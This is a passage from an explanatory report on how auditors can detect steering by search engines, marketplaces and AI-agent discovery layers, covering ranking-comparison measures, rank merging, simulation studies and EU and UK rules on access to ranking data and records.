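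Dobra and Fienberg (2004), in *How Large Is the World Wide Web?*, found strong evidence of this problem in real data. They reanalysed 575 searches that researchers had run on six search engines in December 1997. Together, the engines found 49,416 relevant pages. For eight of the 15 possible pairs of engines, the formula gave an impossible estimate of the total, no higher than the number of pages already found.

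Dobra and Fienberg replaced the formula with a model in which some pages are easier to find than others. The chance $p_{ij}$ that engine $j$ finds page $i$ follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + \beta_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ is how easy the page is to find and $\beta_j$ is how thorough the engine is. This gave about 184,000 relevant pages, so the six engines together had found only 27% of them. HotBot, the engine with the widest coverage, fell from an estimated 34% of the web to about 14%.

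The better model needs several sources, and it still can't count suppliers that no source could list. If Supplier 1 has no website, or every marketplace charges a fee it won't pay, comparing lists won't reveal it. Sites that block AI companies' bots can create similar gaps in several assistants at once.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one source specialises in local firms and the other in large wholesalers, they share few suppliers, so the estimate is too high. Bharat and Broder considered an unlikely but more worrying case, which they called "malicious bias". A search engine could sabotage their measurements by rarely or never returning pages that other engines also had.

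### Comparing the order of two lists

Two sources can return the same suppliers in a different order. Kendall's tau measures agreement by looking at every pair of options that appear in both lists:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

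Tau treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom, and ignores options that appear in only one list. Rank-biased overlap avoids both problems. It looks at the first option in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and gives less weight to each further step. For lists of $K$ options, a version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$\text{RBO}_K = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{K} p^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{K} p^{\,d-1}},$$

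where $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ options that the lists have in common, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink. This table compares four lists with the independent adviser's list, Suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4, using $p = 0.5$:

| List | What changed | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | The last two swapped places | 0.67 | 0.96 |
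| 2, 1, 3, 4 | The first two swapped places | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | Supplier 4 moved to the top | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | Supplier 1 is missing | 1 | 0.27 |

The list without Supplier 1 agrees perfectly with the adviser's by tau, because the three suppliers they share are in the same order, but rank-biased overlap gives it the lowest score of the four. Rank-biased overlap works best when $p$ matches how the agent reads, with a low value for an agent that opens only the top result and a high value for one that reads everything. Neither measure shows which of two lists is better.

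### Merging lists so that one source can't decide the result

An agent that has several lists can merge them into one ranking. Maillé and colleagues built two systems that do this. One ranks pages by their average visibility across sources, measured by the typical click rate for each position. These rates are 0.364 for first place and 0.125, 0.095 and 0.079 for the next three. The other works like a median, so a page needs a good position in at least half of the sources to rank well.

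Suppose four honest sources each return Suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. A fifth source steers towards Supplier 4, leaves out Supplier 1 and returns Suppliers 4, 2, 3 and 5.

| Supplier | Position in the four honest sources | Position in the steered source | Average visibility | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Missing | 0.291 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.095 | 3 |
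| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.136 | 4 |

The steered source moves Supplier 4 from fourth place to second with averages but changes nothing with medians. The same pattern appeared in real searches. When a single engine ranked a page first and the outlier test flagged it, the median method dropped the page from its top ten almost 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for averaging. With 13 engines, one first place adds more to a page's average than tenth place on every engine.

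The median protects the baker only if most sources are honest and independent. If three of the five sources got their results from the same steered index, Supplier 4's median position would be first, and Supplier 1 would disappear.

A median also discards good options that only one source has found, and finding those is much of the reason for asking several. If Supplier 1 appears in one list out of five, a majority rule removes it. So when an agent can compare options directly, as with the price of identical boxes, it should consider every supplier that any source returns. Voting makes more sense for questions the agent can't check, such as which supplier is most reliable.

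### Detecting rare steering

An intermediary might steer only a few requests, perhaps those where its own offers earn the most. If it steers 2% of requests, and an auditor can recognise every case by comparing it with other sources, the chance of catching at least one case in 150 comparisons is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

An auditor who recognises only half the cases needs about 300 comparisons for the same chance. Finding nothing in 150 comparisons therefore doesn't rule out steering at a rate just below 2%, which would affect almost two million requests a day on a service that handles 100 million.

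Recognising a steered result is the harder problem. ICLE's *Defining and Measuring Search Bias* notes that search engines' ranking algorithms naturally differ. One source may put more weight on delivery times, and another may have better data on damaged boxes. If 10% of honest results look as suspicious as steered ones, an auditor making 150 comparisons would flag about 18 cases, only three of which would involve steering.

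If the intermediary's own offers are no better or worse than rivals', honest differences between sources should help those offers about as often as they hurt them, so an auditor can look for an imbalance. But with 18 cases, the expected split is about 10 or 11 in the intermediary's favour and 7 or 8 against, which could easily be chance. To detect rare steering, an auditor needs either thousands of comparisons or a way to check each flagged case, such as comparing the delivered prices of identical products.

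It also helps to choose requests where steering would be profitable. According to Maillé and colleagues, earlier work by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi found that differences between search engines depended on the subject of a search but not on the exact terms used. If so, an auditor would learn more from testing 150 product types than from testing 150 ways to ask for cake boxes.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. If Supplier 4 spreads praise for itself across forums and review sites, several search engines may rank it first even if none of them is steering the agent. An auditor would see sources that agree, and a merged ranking would put Supplier 4 first.

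### When users gain from competing platforms

Two simulation studies from 2026 tested what happens when one agent asks several platforms on a user's behalf. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) based its shopping requests on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods. Each request was matched to one product that the real customer had bought and rated highly. Six simulated platforms each proposed a product and explained why it was suitable. The agent shortlisted three, and a simulated user bought one or none.

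The known product was among the candidates in nearly 90% of cases when the agent asked all six platforms, compared with about 20% when the user went to one platform at random. Users were also 4.2 to 4.8 times as likely to buy the product when the agent asked all six.

Much of this advantage came from the design. A platform that stocked the product was set to include it at least 80% of the time. If only one of the six stocked it, a user who picked a platform at random had a 13% chance of getting it this way, while an agent that asked all six had an 80% chance. Real users don't choose platforms at random, so they would probably gain less from asking all six.

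More platforms did not always help. Going from 6 platforms to 24 made the known product 8 percentage points more likely to be a candidate but 13 points less likely to be bought, because more products were competing for three shortlist places. Lengthening the shortlist from one product to six made the known product 38 points more likely to appear on it, but only 2 points more likely to be bought.

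Platforms that exaggerated were a third of the market but at first won 73% to 78% of the top places on the shortlist. Their share fell to between 36% and 41% when the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience. Purchases of the known product then rose by about 6 points.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, asked when a user is better off with such an agent than with their original platform. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, all the platforms can end up claiming that their product is perfect, leaving the agent to choose at random.

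If the agent does keep a record, it learns about a platform only when the user buys something there. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's average gain is at least

$$G - \frac{n\Psi}{T} - \frac{\delta}{2\nu}.$$

Here $G$ is what the user would gain if the agent knew every product's true value, $n$ is the number of platforms, and $T$ is the number of purchases. $\Psi$ is the cost of learning about one platform, $\delta$ is how much a platform's exaggeration varies, and $\nu$ is how random the agent's choices are.

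Suppose $G$ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, each platform always exaggerates by the same amount, and the agent judges a platform only by the latest purchase there, which makes $\Psi$ at most 1. The formula then guarantees that the user is no worse off after 50 purchases with 10 platforms, or after 100 purchases with 20. A baker who orders boxes once a month would need more than four years to make 50 purchases. If exaggeration varies by as little as 0.04, the guarantee disappears at the level of randomness used in most of the experiments ($\nu = 0.1$).

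Users can gain much sooner than the guarantee implies. In one test, they had clearly gained after 128 rounds, while the formula guaranteed a gain only after 1,465. In a larger simulated market where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users were worse off on average after 64 rounds but 0.048 better off after 4,096, although about a third of them had lost out by then. Without a record of past claims, the average user did worse than on their original platform, however many platforms there were.

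The result was weaker in a market built from Amazon product data, where the 95% confidence interval for the average gain ran from −0.016 to 0.0004. With 16 platforms, the best product available was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the fully simulated market. The agent lost more than 0.039 through the randomness of its choices. These values measured how closely a product's text matched the user's profile, which is a poor guide to satisfaction. When Zheng and colleagues instead used a model trained on ratings, the average gain was positive.

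Users in these studies gained when the platforms offered clearly different products and the agent chose carefully, remembered which claims had proved false, and made enough purchases to learn from. The studies assume that the agent acts in the user's interest, although the company that runs it could also steer the user.

### How many independent sources exist

The main AI assistants' search results differ enough that comparing them seems worthwhile. Amani and colleagues found that pages from the Chinese social media and shopping platform Xiaohongshu were prominent in DeepSeek's search results but absent from those of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ChatGPT also collected about 43 results per user prompt and Grok 41, compared with 17 for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek.

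An auditor who compares the assistants' answers has to check whether each assistant searched the web. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to the companies' models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of them and GPT-5.3 on only 140. A supplier could be missing from GPT-5.3's answer because the model relied on its memory, and then the omission would not be evidence about its search engine.

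Search engines with different brands can return nearly the same results. Maillé and colleagues measured how much of the visibility in one engine's ranking would have to move to match another's. The average for a pair of engines was 67%, but for AOL and Yahoo it was 3%, so asking both would have revealed little more than asking one.

An outlier test can also miss bias when engines share results. AOL, Bing, Lilo and Yahoo passed the tests most often, but Maillé and colleagues warn that this was probably because their results were so similar. In a search for "chrome", Ask and DirectHit had the same three pages at the top, all from a site that no other engine listed. One test flagged neither engine because they had the same top result. The averaging method put two of the site's pages in its merged top ten, while the median method left them out.

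Few companies run an index of the whole web. According to PPC Land's article on a European Commission decision about Google's search data, Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and Bing about 5%. Most of their competitors, including AI services, depend at least partly on a larger company's results. Building a new index is expensive, and many large websites allow only a handful of crawlers. Nearly all of these sites allow Google's because they depend on appearing in its results.

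Outsiders are also losing access to existing indexes. In August 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, which had let other companies' software fetch Bing's results, and directed customers to a tool for AI agents on its cloud platform. Search engines can also block auditors from ordinary search pages, as Google and Startpage did when Maillé and colleagues' tool sent too many requests. The researchers suggested that regulators could stop search engines from blocking research.

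### The EU order to share Google's search data

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with competing search engines in Europe, including AI chatbots that offer search. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date.

Google had offered such data since March 2024, but only one company had bought any, and it took just a small sample. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. To protect users' privacy, Google also removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, according to PPC Land. These would have included most of the rare searches that small engines have the least data on.

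Under the order, Google must provide anonymised records of what people searched for, which results they saw, in what order, and what they clicked on. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the main conditions:

- Google must share the data as quickly as it uses it internally, as far as is technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after a search.
- A company can receive the data for up to five years, at a price based on what it costs Google to share it.
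- The company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million.
- Independent auditors check the company's safeguards before it receives any data and at least once a year afterwards.

This could eventually create more independent sources, because a competitor could see which pages people click on in Google but its own index lacks. The order also bans companies from using the data to systematically copy Google's results, which should push them to develop their own search technology.

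But search engines that learn from the same data may also learn the same biases. Clicks, like past sales, depend partly on where a result ranked before. If Google favours one of its own services, a competitor that treats clicks on Google's results as a sign of quality will rank that service higher too. The two engines would then agree for a reason unrelated to users' needs. Competitors could reduce this problem by correcting for each result's position on the page, which the data includes.

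The order helps small suppliers and auditors less. Before sharing search data, Google must remove queries that contain rare terms, so a search for an obscure box-maker by name may never reach Google's competitors. Companies that receive the data may use it only to improve their search services and can't pass it on, so a researcher could not use it to check Google's rankings.

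## When is access to the inside of a ranking system needed?

An auditor who compares several sources may find that one ranks its owner's supplier unusually high, but not know what the company designed that ranking to do. Outside tests can also miss options that no source lists, and they can't confirm that ordinary users get the same results as the auditor. To fill these gaps, the auditor needs evidence from inside the company, such as ranking code, records of internal tests or saved lists of results.

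### What outside tests leave open

Suppose a company tests two ranking formulas for its discovery layer on live traffic. Formula A brings in $30,000 more commission a month, while formula B leads to 5% fewer complaints, and the company keeps A. An auditor may find that suppliers who pay higher commissions now rank higher. But the same pattern would appear if the company had chosen A to speed up deliveries and the fastest suppliers happened to pay more. Franck and Peitz call this problem an "inferential gap" between a ranking's design and the platform's objective. The record of the experiment, including the reason given for keeping A, would be much better evidence of why the company chose it.

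An auditor doesn't always need to know a ranking system's objective. The European Commission fined Google in 2026 without having to establish why Google had favoured its own services. An auditor needs to know the objective mainly to tell steering from an honest mistake.

Another gap is options that disappear before retrieval, which an independent list of the whole market can reveal. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) used such a list to audit AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars. The method depends on matching names correctly. Venues listed by an outside data provider at first seemed to have 1.7 times the odds of being recommended, but the advantage vanished after the researchers fixed name-matching errors.

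Few markets have a complete census, and a census doesn't show why an option is missing. The intermediary's explanation may not reveal the reason either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe files from a virtual machine that ran Meta's agent Muse. When Meta blocked a web address, the agent received "safety blocklist" as the reason. The blocklist included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press, so Meta's criteria probably went beyond safety.

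The auditor may also see a different system from the one that customers use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) says that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. It cites two problems at Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data that the company had given them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study of it than before. Either problem could mislead researchers even if it was not deliberate.

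### Explanations and private evidence

Asking a system to explain its decisions doesn't solve this. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote system to a bouncer who turns someone away from a club and gives a reason. The person can check that the reason is true of them, but not that the bouncer applies it to everyone. If a discovery layer explains that Supplier 4 came first because it delivers within a week, the baker's agent can confirm the delivery time but can't see whether an equally fast rival would also have come first.

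Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never rule out a hidden reason, because some innocent rule will always fit one decision. False explanations must contradict each other in some cases, so an auditor who collects many of them could in principle find a contradiction, but this can take an impractical number of queries.

A platform's explanations for its recommendations are easier to check when the auditor already knows the facts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them.

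Research on manipulation-resistant auditing builds on this idea. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' method, the auditor collects a set of examples $D_a$ with known correct answers, and treats a system $h$ as genuine only if its error on them is below a limit:

$$L(h, D_a) < \tau.$$

The method assumes that a platform's real system is fairly accurate, so answers that the platform has altered to look fair will contain more errors. Suppose the real system gets 5% of the examples wrong and the altered answers get 15% wrong. An auditor who flags error rates above 10% would catch the alterations. If the alterations raised the error rate only to 7%, the auditor would miss them, so a platform could still hide a small amount of unfairness.

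The auditor has to keep the examples private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can always give answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects. A public dataset is therefore a poor check, and delivered prices from the auditor's own anonymous purchases would be better. Where the scoring rule has to be public, *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes that the auditor decide in advance which versions of the same content count as equivalent, and check those decisions with a human study or another published rule.

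These methods need more work before they can be used on discovery layers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions rather than ranked lists, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) called it an open question whether practical methods exist.

### What X's published code left out

Inside access can also be too limited to answer the question. The social network X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through the roughly 615,000 lines, from the list of posts a user sees to the programs and data that produce it. They sorted the parts by how much an auditor could inspect:

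| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The logic and its values | A filter that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| The logic, but not the values in use | 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the published code |
| Only a request to a hidden service | Labels such as "spam" from X's language model, Grok |
| Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra distribution |

They found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release, including one that concerned paid status. In the 2023 code, a blue checkmark, which users can buy, multiplied an author's scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code passes the checkmark to a ranking model that X did not publish. An auditor can therefore see that the ranking uses paid status, but not whether it raises a post's rank or by how much.

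The release also contained old code that the current system never runs. An auditor who didn't check for this would have reported 36 more missing settings, all of them irrelevant. No outsider can confirm that X runs the published code.

Bekavac and Mayer suggest settling the checkmark question by requesting the model's scores for matched posts with and without a checkmark. A marketplace auditor could test ownership the same way, by having the company score Supplier 4 once as its own subsidiary and once as an independent firm. This would be more direct than a conditioning test because everything else about the offer would stay the same, but it would still miss features that closely track ownership.

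### Legal routes to inside evidence

The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires marketplaces and search engines to publish the main factors behind their rankings and explain why those factors matter most. They must also describe how payment can affect rank and how they treat their own offers differently, but they don't have to reveal their algorithms. The marketplace rules apply only where businesses sell to consumers, so they would not cover a wholesale site that sells only to bakeries.

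The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the package. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament still had no position on 25 October, so the regulation remains in force for now. Repeal would affect the DMA, which borrows the regulation's definition of a search engine. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) argues that legislators would have to renegotiate the DMA first, and could adapt it to AI at the same time.

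Some disclosure would survive because Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) separately requires online platforms to explain their main ranking factors in plain language. The DSA sets stricter duties for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can make them explain how their recommender systems work, and vetted researchers can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks. These risks include harm to consumer protection, so a study of how shoppers are steered might qualify. The law doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that the researcher-access rule doesn't exclude it. Platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

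These large services must also pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. The auditors used a standard derived from financial auditing, and mostly checked whether the right policies and controls existed at one point in time. This works for accounting systems, which change slowly, but a ranking can change from one day to the next, and its effects depend on how people use it. The auditors' methods also differed between platforms. Auditors may also be less critical of a platform when they rely on it for income. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users, so that auditors measure what the system does.

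Under the DMA, the European Commission can demand a gatekeeper's data, algorithms and test records, inspect its premises, appoint outside experts and order it to keep relevant documents. This is the strongest EU route to access, but outsiders see only the evidence that the Commission publishes.

The UK's competition authority (CMA) imposed fair-ranking rules on Google in June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* bars Google from considering whether a site has an advertising or other commercial arrangement with it. Google must also judge its own services by the same objective criteria as other companies' equivalents. These duties also apply to ordinary results that appear within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google can depart from the equal-criteria rule for up to six months when it introduces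 a new search feature. The Professional Publishers Association told Press Gazette that this gives Google too much room to make harmful changes (*CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*).

Google's first compliance report is due on 17 January 2027. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires the report to include supporting data and internal documents, records of tests of new features, and the methods and results of any audits. Google must also describe ranking changes that it considered too minor to announce. This material could help an auditor establish an objective by comparing the reasons Google gave in public with what its staff measured.

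The CMA had planned to require an independent audit of Google's starting position, which several publishers and rivals supported. Google called the audit unnecessary and offered to audit itself. In its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA settled for a written plan from Google but kept the power to commission a report from an outside expert if it has concerns.

None of these routes was designed for agents, and their coverage is uneven:

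| Route | AI assistants | Tool registries | Search services sold to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Unclear, unless the assistant counts as a search engine or marketplace | Mostly outside, if the tools are for businesses | Possibly, if the service searches the whole web |
| DSA, Article 27 | Only if the assistant counts as an online platform | Possibly, but small companies are exempt | Probably not |
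| DSA audits and researcher access | Only if the EU designates the service as very large | Probably too small | Probably too small, unless part of a very large search engine |
| DMA information powers | The law lists virtual assistants, but the EU must designate the service | Only if part of a gatekeeper's designated service | Only if part of a gatekeeper's designated service |
| UK fair-ranking rules | AI features within Google Search | No | No, unless Google's own search results reach UK users this way |

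The UK rules apply to results Google shows to people or organisations in the UK, and the CMA considers it reasonable to rely on the location a device reports. It is unclear how the rules would apply to a British baker whose agent runs on a server abroad. The closest UK parallel to regulating a tool registry is a set of voluntary commitments that the CMA accepted from Apple and Google in February 2026. According to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, the commitments give businesses more information about how the two companies review and rank apps.

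### Records that would make later audits possible

Legal access is of little use if the company never kept the evidence. Suppose the baker complains in March about an order placed in December. By then, prices, listings and the ranking formula may all have changed. A useful record of the December request would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and ranking version | 5 December, 10:02, version 41 |
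| Request | 5,000 recycled-cardboard cake boxes within two weeks |
| Matches before filtering | Suppliers 1 to 10 |
| Removed by a filter | Suppliers 1 and 2, by the region filter |
| Cut for space | Suppliers 7 to 10 |
| List returned | Suppliers 3, 4, 5 and 6, with their descriptions and labels |
| Payment and ownership | Supplier 4 has the same owner as the discovery layer |

This record would show that Supplier 1 was among the layer's matches and that a region filter removed it. The auditor could then check whether the filter was correct and whether it removed rivals more often than the owner's suppliers. If Supplier 1 had been missing from the matches, the auditor would look at admission or indexing instead.

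The layer should record the actual values that went into its ranking formula, because an explanation that someone writes later could be false. With those values and the right version of the code, an auditor can rerun the ranking and check whether it produces the same list. This also helps confirm that the company used the code it disclosed. Language models may label the same listing differently each time, so the layer would also have to save each label and the instructions that produced it.

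An agent's developer can keep its own copy of each list of options that the discovery layer returns. If these copies differ from the layer's records, either the records are wrong or the agent received something else. Digital signatures on the lists would prevent either side from changing its copy undetected. The developer's copies come from ordinary purchases, so an auditor can also compare what customers' agents received with what it received itself. But the copies contain only the options that the layer returned, so they can't replace the layer's record of the options it removed.

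Paid and owned placements need labels that software can read. The DSA requires platforms to mark advertisements so that people can recognise them, but the marking may not reach an agent that gets results as text. A listing could instead carry separate fields for whether the seller paid for its position, whether the intermediary owns the seller, and what any endorsement is based on. Separate fields matter because agents in the ACES experiments avoided sponsored products but strongly favoured endorsed ones, and a single "promoted" field would not distinguish the two.

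### What a log of listings proves

A tool registry could also keep a tamper-evident log of every listing, change and removal. In a simple version, a mathematical function $H$ turns each entry $e_n$ and the previous entry's fingerprint into a new fingerprint:

$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1}).$$

Changing an old log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so anyone who saved a recent fingerprint can tell if the operator rewrites the history. Outsiders also need to compare their fingerprints with each other, in case the operator shows them different logs.

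*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a discovery system that includes such a log. A central body approves registries. Each registry checks who controls an agent, publishes the agent's details and records the registration in the log. A separate service, the resolver, copies these details and answers searches with a list of candidates. An agent can check the candidates' certificates and log entries before connecting to one.

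If Supplier 1 offered its quotes through an agent in this system, the log could prove that the supplier had registered by a certain date with a certain certificate, and that nobody had since altered that entry. It could also show whether the registration was still active on the day of the baker's request. This would help refute a claim that Supplier 1 was never eligible.

The log would not prove that Supplier 1's boxes were good or its description accurate. Zhang and colleagues state that their design does not guarantee an agent's quality or good behaviour. The log also does not record the resolver's answers, so a resolver could leave out Supplier 1 or rank it last while the supplier's log entry remained intact. Detecting that would require logging the candidate sets too.

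The system also has several points at which someone could exclude an agent. The central body can revoke a whole registry, and the resolver filters out agents that don't meet the required level of authentication. A log of removals should therefore record each of these decisions and the rule applied. Pautsch and colleagues propose marking agents as active, deprecated, rotated, retired or revoked, but leave open who should have the authority to change an agent's status.

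### Objections to disclosure

Companies argue that rankings are trade secrets, and some secrecy is reasonable because a competitor could copy a formula that took years to develop. The usual solution is to disclose the details confidentially to a regulator or an auditor. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google can omit commercially harmful details from its public notices of ranking changes, but it must give those details to the CMA and explain why it withheld them. The public still has to trust the CMA's judgment, which is better than relying on Google's alone.

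Sellers might also use disclosed ranking factors to manipulate their rankings. The CMA does not expect Google to publish information that could lead to manipulation. The risk is greatest for exact weights and spam filters, which companies could show only to auditors. It is much smaller for ownership and payment, since knowing that the intermediary owns Supplier 4 doesn't help a rival write a misleading listing.

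Privacy is a harder problem, because search records can reveal a person's health, finances or politics. For example, X's code includes an option, off by default, to record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user received. This record would help an auditor look for political bias, but it would also reveal a lot about the user. Companies can reduce the risk by removing names, deleting records after a fixed period and letting auditors work only in a secure system, but an unusual query may identify someone even after names are removed. Logs of listings and removals raise fewer privacy concerns because they describe sellers and tools rather than users.

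Keeping records also costs money. If each record takes up 10 kilobytes, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce a terabyte of records daily. A random 1% sample would take up only 10 gigabytes a day, and if the service steered 2% of requests, the sample would still contain about 20,000 steered requests. The company must not be able to choose which requests enter the sample. The sample may also miss the particular order a customer complains about, so the agent's developer would still need its own copies of the records.

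Reporting to regulators adds staff and legal costs. Google said that the UK's proposed compliance requirements were disproportionate and could divert resources from innovation. The CMA calculated that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's general search would be enough to cover the cost of the rules. A small tool registry doesn't have comparable revenue to cover such costs, but it should still be able to keep logs. In Zhang and colleagues' prototype, registering an agent took an average of 58 milliseconds, including the log entry.
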